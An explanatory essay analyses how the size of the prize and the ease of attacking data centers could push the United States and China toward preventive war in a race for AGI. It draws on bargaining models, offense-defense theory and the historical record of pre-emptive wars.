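# The Size of the Prize and the Ease of Attack as Sources of Crisis Instability in AI Rivalry

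## What crisis instability means in a rivalry over AI

Crisis instability exists when each side gains by acting before the other, so that fear of being second can itself start a conflict. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. Analysts now apply it to the competition between states over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all such tasks. A government that expects a rival to build either one first might speed up its own program, sabotage the rival's, or attack it with missiles. Analysts disagree about what would create this pressure to act first, and therefore about how strong it would be.

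One source of crisis instability is the size of the prize, meaning what the winner of the race would gain over the loser. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could speed up all its later military innovation. It might then reach a "strategic monopoly", a degree of power that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to its will. To a government that fears this, even an attack with heavy losses and poor odds can look better than subjection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that adversaries of the United States could accept the risk of nuclear war to escape a threat to their sovereignty. On this view, strong defenses make a first move harder without making it unattractive. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that AI projects are easy to damage, but its account of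 the motive does not depend on that.

The opposite answer starts from the possibility that a lead would be worth little. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner disarm or conquer a nuclear-armed state that has taken care to protect its weapons, though it would help in fights over marginal territory and against countries without nuclear weapons. He concludes that leaders have less reason for extreme measures than the talk of wonder weapons implies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If these claims are right, there is little reason to attack even unprotected data centers. A missile might well wreck one,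 but denying a rival a modest and brief advantage would not justify firing on a nuclear power.

Patell and Guest survey estimates of how likely preventive conflict is, placing Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors, of the US research institute RAND, at the low one. The estimates differ partly because they start from different assumptions. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that these beliefs also imply a higher risk of great-power war. A state that races for superintelligence on these grounds should expect its rival to think it worth fighting over.

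### The rivals and their data centers

China and the United States matter most here. Rendall and colleagues put both at the forefront of AI development and note that both have nuclear weapons. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the race as a contest between these two. It is less certain that both are racing. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale that far.

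In the United States, companies build AI systems and the government buys from them, but foreign observers may not make this distinction. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. They say Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, as an extension of American state power.

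AI systems depend on physical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most computing power for AI sat in large data centers, and Rendall and colleagues add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. However, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst describes hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and doubts that either side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. The concentration also may not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible, in the long run, on widely accessible hardware.

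### Acting out of fear

A bank run is a familiar example of crisis instability. Most depositors would leave their money in the bank if they were sure everyone else would too. But only those who withdraw early are certain to be paid, so a rumor can empty a sound bank even if no depositor wishes it harm.

States with AI weapons could face something similar, made worse by how little each knows about the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "digital first-strike" incentive that arises from secrecy and the possibility that whoever deploys such weapons first might gain an irreversible advantage. Fearon plays down most AI war scenarios but takes this one more seriously. He thinks a cold, premeditated nuclear strike is unlikely even if AI improved its chances of success, and sees more risk in each side fearing that the other will strike first during an intense crisis or at the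 start of a war.

Fear can prompt a state to attack in two ways. It may attack pre-emptively because it believes the other side is about to strike, or preventively because it expects the other side to become much stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, which would have been a preventive attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that pre-emptive war may be lawful but preventive war usually is not.

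Writers on AI often blur preventive and preemptive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "preventive action" against a superintelligence project in one passage and a "preemptive attack" on one in another. Most of the attacks this literature discusses are preventive, because the attacker fears a future capability rather than missiles already on their way.

Strictly, only the state that expects to fall behind has a preventive motive, since the state that expects to pull ahead would rather wait. This motive leads to crisis instability once the leader sees the attack coming, because the leader then also has a reason to strike first. Mueller lists destroying the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them as one way to protect an AI program, and he warns that doing so could trigger a major war between China and the United States.

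### The prize and the ease of attack

The prize, V, is the advantage in power, security and wealth that the winner of an AI race gains over the loser, counting how long it lasts. In a race between two firms to invent the same drug, V is large if the first to finish gets a twenty-year patent, but small if the second can sell a copy within a month, however good the drug is.

Because V measures the gap between winning and losing, it can grow without the winner getting any richer. Suppose the winner gets 60 units of whatever both sides want and the loser gets 40. V is then 20. If the winner still gets 60 but the loser gets nothing, V is 60. A government may therefore see a very large prize in a race it has no ambition to win, because it fears losing. Patell and Guest have this case in mind when they write about "trampling", the use of an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival.

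The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest's definition also requires that the holder be able to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, and add that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, which would make them easier to reassure. A race is winner-take-all when the first to arrive gets nearly all of the prize. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of the present race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

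The offense-defense balance is a separate quantity that measures how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. If a cheap bolt cutter can open an expensive bicycle lock, offense has the advantage, which strategists call offense dominance. They call the opposite case, in which the lock holds until the thief gives up, defense dominance. The balance depends on how many weak points there are as well as how well each is protected. Mueller notes that an attacker can strike an AI program at many places, including its power supply and its researchers, so a defender who leaves some of them unguarded may have gained very little by guarding the rest.

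### Three ways to move first

Sprinting ahead means pouring resources into one's own program, and perhaps skipping safety work, to finish first. It is aimed at a close competitor, level or just behind, who could still win. A sprint does not damage anyone's equipment. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the decision to accelerate as a tradeoff between the advantage of being first and the added risk.

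Sabotage means secretly or deniably damaging a rival's project, such as by hacking it or working through insiders. It makes most sense while the project is unfinished and the rival is ahead or seems about to pull away. Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for superintelligence mainly by threatening this kind of sabotage.

An armed strike on data centers, chip factories or power plants is harder to disown than sabotage. Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. The obvious target is a rival that is about to win and that sabotage has failed to slow. A state that already has AGI might also attack a rival that is about to catch up, to keep its monopoly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash judge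 a war to preserve a monopoly more likely than a war to prevent one, though they think both are unlikely in absolute terms.

A trailing state may also make none of these moves. Mueller suggests that China might follow closely, let the Americans win the race, take what it can through espionage, and bet on using the technology better than its inventors do. A government with that plan would destroy what it hopes to copy if it wrecked the American program.

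### Two offense-defense balances

Arguments about offense and defense in AI often involve two different questions: how easy it is to attack an AI project today, and how easy attack would become for whoever wins the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, defense will have the upper hand in conventional war, because attacking troops must still cross open ground and AGI would make the fire directed at them more accurate. These claims could both be true, since the first concerns a building in 2025 and the second concerns armies after the race. If so, a state could easily destroy its rival's data center but would have little reason to, because defense would have the upper hand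 after the race.

The confusion also works in reverse. If engineers found an affordable way to bury and seal every large data center, an observer who looked only at the buildings would conclude that defense now dominates and stop worrying. But if AGI were still expected to give its first owner the means to disarm everyone else, the trailing government would be as frightened as before, even though the data centers would be harder to attack.

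The prize, V, includes the ease of attack that victory would bring, along with wealth and influence. The ease of attacking projects today instead affects the cost of a first move and its chance of success. Fearon's guess about defense therefore bears less on V than it seems to, because it covers a world in which several states have AGI, whereas V depends on what a sole owner could do. He grants that a sole owner's AGI could greatly strengthen offense, at least for a while, if it could find every intrusion in its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. He says he does not know whether this is realistic. His confidence that the prize is modest rests on nuclear deterrence.

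The size of the prize and the ease of attack affect each other. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks on AI projects, or the mere threat of them, make a big lead harder to achieve, so the prize can be smaller when projects are easy to attack. They also allow that developers might use AI to reliably secure their systems against cyberattack, but say nobody yet knows whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. If it favors defenders, a trailing state would have a reason to attack while its rival's systems were still vulnerable.

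## How easy attack creates pressure to strike first

The idea that easy attack invites war is decades older than the AI debate. The economist Thomas Schelling described one version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the householder may fire because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may fire because he guesses what the householder is thinking. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He worried that a temptation to strike first, too small to cause an attack by itself, could grow as each side took the other's fear into account.

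The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1989 that fear would not compound in this way between rational adversaries. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), adds that if neither side wants to attack unless the other does, they need only reassure each other, and he finds it far-fetched that two governments could not do this. The objection also weakens the comparison with a bank run, because two governments can confer before acting, while thousands of depositors cannot. But reassurance fails when a government would gain by attacking right after giving it.

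In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis looks at the years before a crisis, when steps a state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbors less safe, so they arm in turn. He argues that how bad this gets depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. These two factors combine to give four possible worlds.

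| | Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations | Outsiders can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage | The most dangerous world: a state that only wants safety has to arm like an aggressor | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can recognize an aggressor's preparations |
| Defense has the advantage | Neighbors still alarm each other, but a state can protect itself without threatening them much | The safest world: states buy defenses and alarm nobody |

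AI makes it hard to tell preparation for attack from preparation for defense. A program that finds software flaws helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them, so a foreign government that discovers such a program learns little about its purpose.

Stephen Van Evera, who developed Jervis's argument furthest, listed more than ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. One involves windows of opportunity, periods in which a state holds an advantage that it expects to lose. When attack is easy, a small change in the ratio of forces has a large effect on who could conquer whom. Windows therefore become larger, and states are more tempted to launch preventive attacks before they close.

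### When no peaceful bargain can hold

Wars are costly, so two states that can foresee one should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. Fearon asks what stops them. He imagines two people dividing $100, who can either agree on a split or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20). Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, and there are many such splits.

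An advantage to striking first can undermine peace. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a fair gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep an agreement to leave each other alone. The prospect of meeting again does not deter them, because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate later.

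The same problem can be written as a formula. Fearon sets the value of the prize at 1 and measures the costs of war relative to it. Writing that value as V instead makes the effect of the prize's size explicit. Suppose state A wins with probability pF if it strikes first and with a lower probability pS if state B strikes first. Their costs of war are cA and cB, and neither state is risk-seeking.

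1. If A strikes first, it can expect pF × V − cA. It will keep the peace only if its peaceful share is worth at least that much.
2. If B strikes first, A wins with chance pS, so B wins with chance 1 − pS. B can expect (1 − pS) × V − cB, and will keep the peace only for a share worth at least that.
3. The two shares add up to V. Peace is therefore possible only if the two demands together come to no more than V.
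4. Adding the demands and simplifying gives the condition for peace: (pF − pS) × V must not exceed cA + cB.

The first-strike gain, pF − pS, is the improvement in a state's chances from attacking before its rival does. When this gain multiplied by the prize is greater than the combined costs of war, no division of the prize will satisfy both sides. In the illustrative figures below, the two states are equally strong and the costs of war are 20 for each side, 40 in all.

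| Prize V | Chance of winning if first / if second | First-strike gain × V | What striking first is worth to each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 30 | 45 | An even split gives each 50, so peace holds |
| 1,000 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 100 | 530 | The two demands total 1,060, more than there is to divide, so peace fails |
| 1,000 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 480 | An even split gives each 500, so peace holds |

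The first-strike gain is three times as large in the top row as in the middle row, yet peace fails in the middle row because the prize there is ten times larger. With costs of 40, the gain has to exceed 0.4 to destroy every bargain over a prize of 100, but only 0.04 if the prize is 1,000. With no first-strike gain, V has no effect through this channel, and the range of acceptable divisions stays 40 units wide however large the prize is.

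The result in the middle row also assumes that the costs of war are small compared with the prize. If they totaled 400 instead of 40, peace would hold there too. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than anything either hoped to win, so a large prize makes a small first-strike gain dangerous only if governments expect the prize to outweigh those costs.

Fearon doubts that the condition has often been met in full. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer, and even in July they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks first-strike gains more often make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would accept. In the top row of the table, for example, the gain cuts the range of acceptable divisions from 40 units to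 10, so a misjudgment of the rival's strength or resolve that the wider range would have absorbed could now lead to war. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching guide, also distinguishes the rare case in which the advantage of striking first outweighs the costs of war from the more common one in which it only leaves less room for a deal.

### An easy target is not always worth hitting first

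An offensive advantage can mean that a state is more likely to win if it attacks than if it waits. Fearon shows that only this kind of advantage creates the gunslingers' problem. The term can also mean that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, which leaves fewer acceptable bargains but does not by itself make agreements unenforceable.

Data centers are easy to hit, but that alone does not make it an advantage to strike first. Suppose two rivals each depend on a few unprotected data centers and keep their missiles elsewhere. If one wrecks the other's data centers, the victim can still fire back and do the same damage, so going first gains nothing.

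If the victim would have struck back with AI systems running in the data centers it has just lost, the attack has removed its means of retaliation, and the gain from striking first could be very large. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, observes that nuclear weapons favor defense when an enemy cannot destroy them in a first strike, but would favor attack if a state kept them on bombers crowded onto exposed airfields. Concentrated computing power resembles those bombers to the extent that a state needs it to retaliate. But if there are too many targets to hit without nuclear weapons, as one RAND analyst thinks, neither side could count on destroying the other's means of retaliation in a first strike.

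Better defenses can increase the pressure to strike first. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance and that defensive ones such as anti-ballistic missiles can be highly destabilizing. A missile defense too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so its owner does better by striking first. An AI system that protected a country's networks only against a weakened enemy could have the same effect.

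A lead in AI also differs from an offensive advantage. Fearon describes Germany's early skill with tanks in the 1930s as a change in the balance of power, whereas many historians hold that tanks gave offense the advantage. He points out that Germany had worked out how to use tanks before other countries did. If its neighbors had understood them equally well, the defender might have been better off. In the formula, a state that alone has excellent hacking tools is more likely to win whether it strikes first or second, so the gap between pF and pS need not widen. Its rival may then have to accept a worse bargain, but both may still prefer some bargain to war.

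### Cyberattack on AI projects

A cyberattack could steal a rival's model, corrupt its training or shut down the data center that runs it. It is hard to say whether AI will make such attacks easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose their target and timing. Defenders design the network that attackers must cross and can monitor it, and an attack takes time.

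He also went through 48 further propositions about cyber conflict, gathered by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Jervis himself. According to several of them, cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons, their usefulness is short-lived, surprise matters more than in other kinds of conflict, and warning of an attack is difficult. A tool that exploits an unknown flaw is most useful before the victim finds and repairs it, so a state that expects a war has a reason to use it early. Other propositions make cyberattack look less decisive, including one that its effects tend to be small and reversible. A government would gain little by being first to cause a brief outage.

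Lohn considered how AI might affect each of these arguments and found 44 likely effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders. He concludes that cyber conflict has too many sides for a single answer, and he calls his assessments preliminary. One difficulty is that the balance could refer to the cost of attacking, the damage done, or how far one state can coerce another, and a change in one may not show up in the others. Even cost is hard to estimate, and the figures that Lohn and his colleagues published for offensive operations differed by six orders of magnitude. He thinks it is probably neither feasible nor desirable to define one balance for all these purposes.

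### How the balance changes with scale

Some of the disagreement may arise because the offense-defense balance changes as both sides spend more. One common definition of the balance is the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's at which the attacker can just win. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can go around it, but a wall twice as long may stop the attacker. Doubling both budgets could therefore turn a weak defense into a strong one.

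To work out how the balance shifts, they use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's effort into its expected success. One of their models covers zero days, the flaws in software that its makers and users do not know about. The system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender, who repairs whatever it finds, D of them. As long as neither number is greater than N, the attacker can expect to be left with

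A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. This is the number it found multiplied by the fraction that the defender missed.

Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender always search for them equally hard. If each finds 2, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws, meaning ones the defender missed (2 × 8/10). If each finds 5, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds 8, the number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all 10, it falls to zero. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, because it has found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion.

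If AI multiplies both sides' ability to find flaws, it could help attackers for a time and defenders in the end. The model does not estimate how long that would take. It assumes no new flaws appear during the search, but companies constantly write new code, so the advantage passes to the defender only if it can find flaws faster than programmers add them. The model also assumes each side's discoveries are independent. Two sides using similar AI tools might find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would favor the defender.

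The rivals are also unlikely to improve at the same pace. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect whoever spends most on computing power to reach new capabilities first, and others to follow as training becomes cheaper. In the interval, the leader could find and repair its flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and could also break into a rival that has not yet done the same. Only the leader has this advantage, so it comes closer to Fearon's balance of power than to offense dominance.

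None of this shows how much a state gains by striking first. Jervis treated the cost of attack and the advantage of striking first as two parts of one balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe study only cost, because they accept a later proposal to treat first-strike advantage as a separate concept. A finding that AI makes attack cheap would therefore not establish the size of the first-strike advantage, which is the crucial term in Fearon's condition.

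### The historical record

Pre-emptive wars are rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in 1995 work cited by the Carnegie Council, counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six-Day War of 1967. For scale, the list of interstate wars that Fearon uses has 67 since 1815. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts the two types together and puts them at 29 percent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. If both counts are roughly right, most of the wars in that 29 percent were preventive.

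Reiter's count is strong evidence against the idea that fear of a surprise attack often starts wars by itself. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that a first-strike gain makes other disputes harder to settle, because a war that resulted would be recorded as a war over territory or alliances. The count might also be higher if states had not foreseen some dangerous first-strike gains and removed them, as nuclear powers did by putting missiles on submarines.

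In 1997, Fearon ran a broader test of whether wars are more common when offense has the advantage, using the political scientist Jack Levy's data on great-power wars. He compared the years from 1648 to 1789 with those from 1815 to 1913. He judged the balance between offense and defense from the wars themselves rather than by classifying weapons, because many weapons serve both purposes and their effects are hard to add up. He took long wars of attrition as a sign that defense had the advantage and short, decisive wars as a sign that offense did. He judged the earlier period more defensive because it was an age of fortresses and sieges.

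| | 1648–1789 (defense ahead) | 1815–1913 (offense ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 38,620 |

On these figures, the great powers fought each other less than a third as often when offense had the advantage, the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera predict. But the comparison covers only two periods, which differed in much besides military technology. Fearon also reports evidence that supports their prediction. Nuclear weapons, which make conquest of their owners almost impossible, have coincided with a long peace among the major powers. Distance also protects defenders, and 59 of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 were between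 neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by sea. Both facts may have other explanations, since wars between great powers had already been growing rarer since 1495, and neighbors have more to quarrel about.

Van Evera's review of European history after 1815 supports the theory, but he counts diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance. When Britain was ready to side against any aggressor, he treats defense as having the advantage because conquest was difficult. Fearon objects that this comes close to explaining peace by the fact that states were trying to keep it. He allows, however, that governments may react to easy attack. After Napoleon, European leaders understood what mass armies could do and may have cooperated more closely for that reason. In that case easy attack is still dangerous, but it need not lead to more wars.

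Fearon's preferred explanation is that rulers fear decisive warfare. A king can fight over a border town without risking his throne when wars end in stalemate, but not when they end in total victory or defeat. Fearon illustrates this with a state that cares more about its last province than about an extra one. If war brings total victory or elimination with equal chances, the state will accept any peace that leaves it more than 25 percent of its region. If victory, elimination, and a stalemate that leaves it half the region are all equally likely, it holds out for about 32 percent. Two such states would therefore both accept a wider range of peace settlements when war would be decisive.

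*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a related result with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when the balance is intermediate, because deterring an attack takes large armies and the wars that break out are large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker.

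It is unclear how far this reassurance applies to AI. A ruler who expected a rival's superintelligence to drive him from power anyway would have much less to lose by fighting.

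## How a large and lasting prize creates pressure to act early

A state can have reason to attack even if striking first gives it no advantage. In Fearon's condition for peace, bargains fail because a state's chances are better if it strikes first than if it strikes second. They can also fail because its chances are better now than they will be in five years. A government in this position worries less about a surprise attack than about the terms its rival could dictate later, and it weighs those terms against what it could win by fighting now.

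The rising state would usually prefer to avoid the war, and it can promise to be generous once it is strong. But nobody can make it keep the promise when it is strong enough to take more, and both governments know this in advance. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out when the problem leads to war. The rising state can offer concessions now to make up for what its rival will lose later. War becomes possible when the rival's expected loss is more than the rising state could hand over today. Suppose the two states are dividing benefits worth 100, with 20 arriving before the balance of power shifts and 80 afterwards. Each side loses 15 from fighting, whenever the war happens, and the winner takes all the benefits still to come.

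1. Today the declining state would win a war with a chance of 60 percent, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45.
2. After the shift its chance will be only 20 percent, so fighting then would be worth 0.2 × 80 − 15 = 1. The rising state will have no reason to offer it more than that.
3. To keep the peace, the rising state must therefore make up the other 44 now. It has only 20 to give.

The rising state would willingly concede more to avoid war. Fighting today is worth only 25 to it (0.4 × 100 − 15), while giving its rival 46 of the 100 would leave it with 54. But 26 of those 46 would have to come from the later benefits, and the declining state cannot rely on a promise about those. If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 55 percent, waiting would leave it with 29, and a concession of 16 today would be enough to prevent the war.

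In this example, peace fails if the declining state's chances drop by more than ten percentage points. The longer the benefits last, the smaller the drop that peace can survive. If only 10 of the 100 arrived before the shift and 90 after it, even a five-point drop would be too much, because the declining state would lose more by waiting and the rising state would have less to offer in the meantime.

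A related model in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) also lets the cost of war vary. If the declining power's cost of war is low enough, no concession can prevent it from attacking. If war is costly enough, the declining power has no reason to attack. Between these limits, the outcome depends on both sides' costs, the size of the shift in power and the expected future value of the disputed prize. The lower that value, the smaller the concessions the rising power needs to make to keep the peace.

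### Which shifts in power are dangerous

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that fear of decline has driven many of the largest wars, typically started by the leading military power when it expected to fall steeply and could not prevent it. He thinks Germany went to war in 1914 because its leaders expected Russia to overtake it, although other historians put more weight on miscalculation. If Copeland is right, an AI rivalry is most dangerous when the state with the stronger armed forces is falling behind in AI and does not expect to catch up. A state that still expects to catch up would do better to spend its money on AI than on war.

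In Powell's model, neither state chooses the shift in power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. A rival that sees the investment can threaten war to stop it. The threat is believable only if the rival would lose more from the resulting shift in power than from fighting a preventive war. If the threat is believable and the rival would see the investment, the government has no reason to invest, and peace holds.

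Secrecy changes this result because a government that thinks it can arm unnoticed may try, and a rival that suspects this may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that is not arming. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Making AI projects easier to destroy could therefore lead to more mistaken attacks as well as more justified ones.

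Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images show roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but that it is much harder to tell what algorithms are running in a data center or what the resulting systems can do. This will become harder still as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies inside the leading project could provide some of this information.

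Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, also explains why superintelligence would make the commitment problem worse. States keep treaties partly because others can punish them for cheating, for example by cutting trade or military cooperation. By definition, nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks rivals would find another state's superintelligence unacceptable because of how that state might use it. If the winner could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone, rivals would much prefer that to risking nuclear war.

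Delaney thinks a state that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive advantage. A reader of his essay who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, because the winner would still need to disable a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Delaney suggests that reliable lie detection might let leaders prove they meant to keep a treaty. A superintelligence that refused to help its own government subjugate others might also make that government's promises believable, though foreign governments would need a way to verify that it would refuse.

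### When an attack would pay

A trailing government has to decide whether attacking is better than waiting. This comparison can be reduced to four quantities:

- q is the chance that the attack stops the rival's project.
- r is the chance that the rival would otherwise reach a decisive lead.
- L is the loss the government would suffer if the rival did reach one.
- K is the cost of attacking, including the rival's retaliation.

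An attack is worthwhile if q × r × L, the expected loss it prevents, is greater than K. L is one part of the prize V and excludes anything the government might have gained by winning the race itself.

Suppose r is 0.5 and K is 10. If L is 80, an attack is worthwhile once q is above 25 percent, because 0.25 × 0.5 × 80 = 10. If L is 8, no attack is worthwhile, because even one that was certain to work would prevent an expected loss of only 4.

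Strong defenses make an attack less likely to work and more costly, so they lower q and raise K. The table keeps r at 0.5.

| Situation | q | L | K | Expected loss prevented | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses, small loss | 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 3.2 | No |
| Weak defenses, large loss | 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 32 | Yes |
| Strong defenses, large loss | 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 8 | No |
| Strong defenses, very large loss | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
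| Almost perfect defenses, very large loss | 0.01 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | No |

Strong defenses prevent an attack when the loss is 80, but not when it is 1,000. A government would then attack even if it thought its chance of success, q, was only 5 percent. Defenses can still prevent the attack if they bring q close enough to zero, because a government gains nothing from an attack that cannot work, however much it fears the loss.

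The last two rows do not show that K can grow with L for nuclear powers. For them, most of K is the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war, multiplied by how bad that war would be. If a government thinks nuclear war would be about as bad as subjection to its rival, L cancels out of the rule. If the rest of K is small, attacking is then worthwhile only if q × r is greater than the chance of nuclear war. With q at 0.4 and r at 0.5, a government would attack if it thought this chance was below 20 percent. So a huge prize makes leaders willing to accept large risks, but they would still care whether the chance of nuclear war was 5 percent or 50 percent.

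The rule compares attacking only with doing nothing, although a government could also speed up its own program, steal the rival's work or negotiate. It also treats stopping a project as a single event, but an attack that only delays the project by a year should count for much less, unless the attacker can use the year to catch up.

Most disputes about preventive attack on AI projects are about one of these four numbers. Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If so, L is modest for any well-armed nuclear power.

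### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash asked whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They set aside whether rapid technical progress will continue and asked what would follow politically if it did. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the study uses four variables, which correspond closely to the terms of the rule.

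| Variable in the study | How it applies to AGI | Term in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The danger grows if leaders expect AGI to change the balance quickly and for good. It falls if AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because others have time to catch up. | r and L |
| How effective prevention would be | An attack must be able to forestall the state's decline. This is easier if AGI depends on a few vulnerable sites. | q |
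| How much prevention would cost | Dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centers make an attack more costly. An attack that led to general war could bring about the fate it was meant to prevent. | K |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | A state has more to fear from a rival that it expects to attack it, or to make extreme demands, once the rival is stronger. | L |

The last variable explains why the same technology can alarm one government and not another. By most accounts, the United States is more likely than China to build AGI first, yet Britain does not plan to bomb American data centers. China has more reason than Britain to expect that a far stronger United States would use its position against it.

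Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged that war is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgment.

The rule suggests one reason for the difference. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it has evidence about r and L that other states lack. It may also hope that its AI will make an attack more likely to succeed and limit retaliation. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, using the weapons it already has, against a rival that may be about to become much stronger.

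Some people in Washington are already thinking about attacking while the United States is ahead. According to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Jacob Stokes of the Centre for a New American Security said American agencies should prepare for the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centers to stop China from reaching AGI first. He wanted them to work out which facilities to hit and with what, and to consider whether the strikes could lead to general war. These questions bear on q and K. Such advice may also make China see conflict as closer to inevitable.

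The study finds the danger highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Leaders who held these beliefs about the prize, and who also believed that force could prevent the outcome without a general war, "might roll the iron dice".

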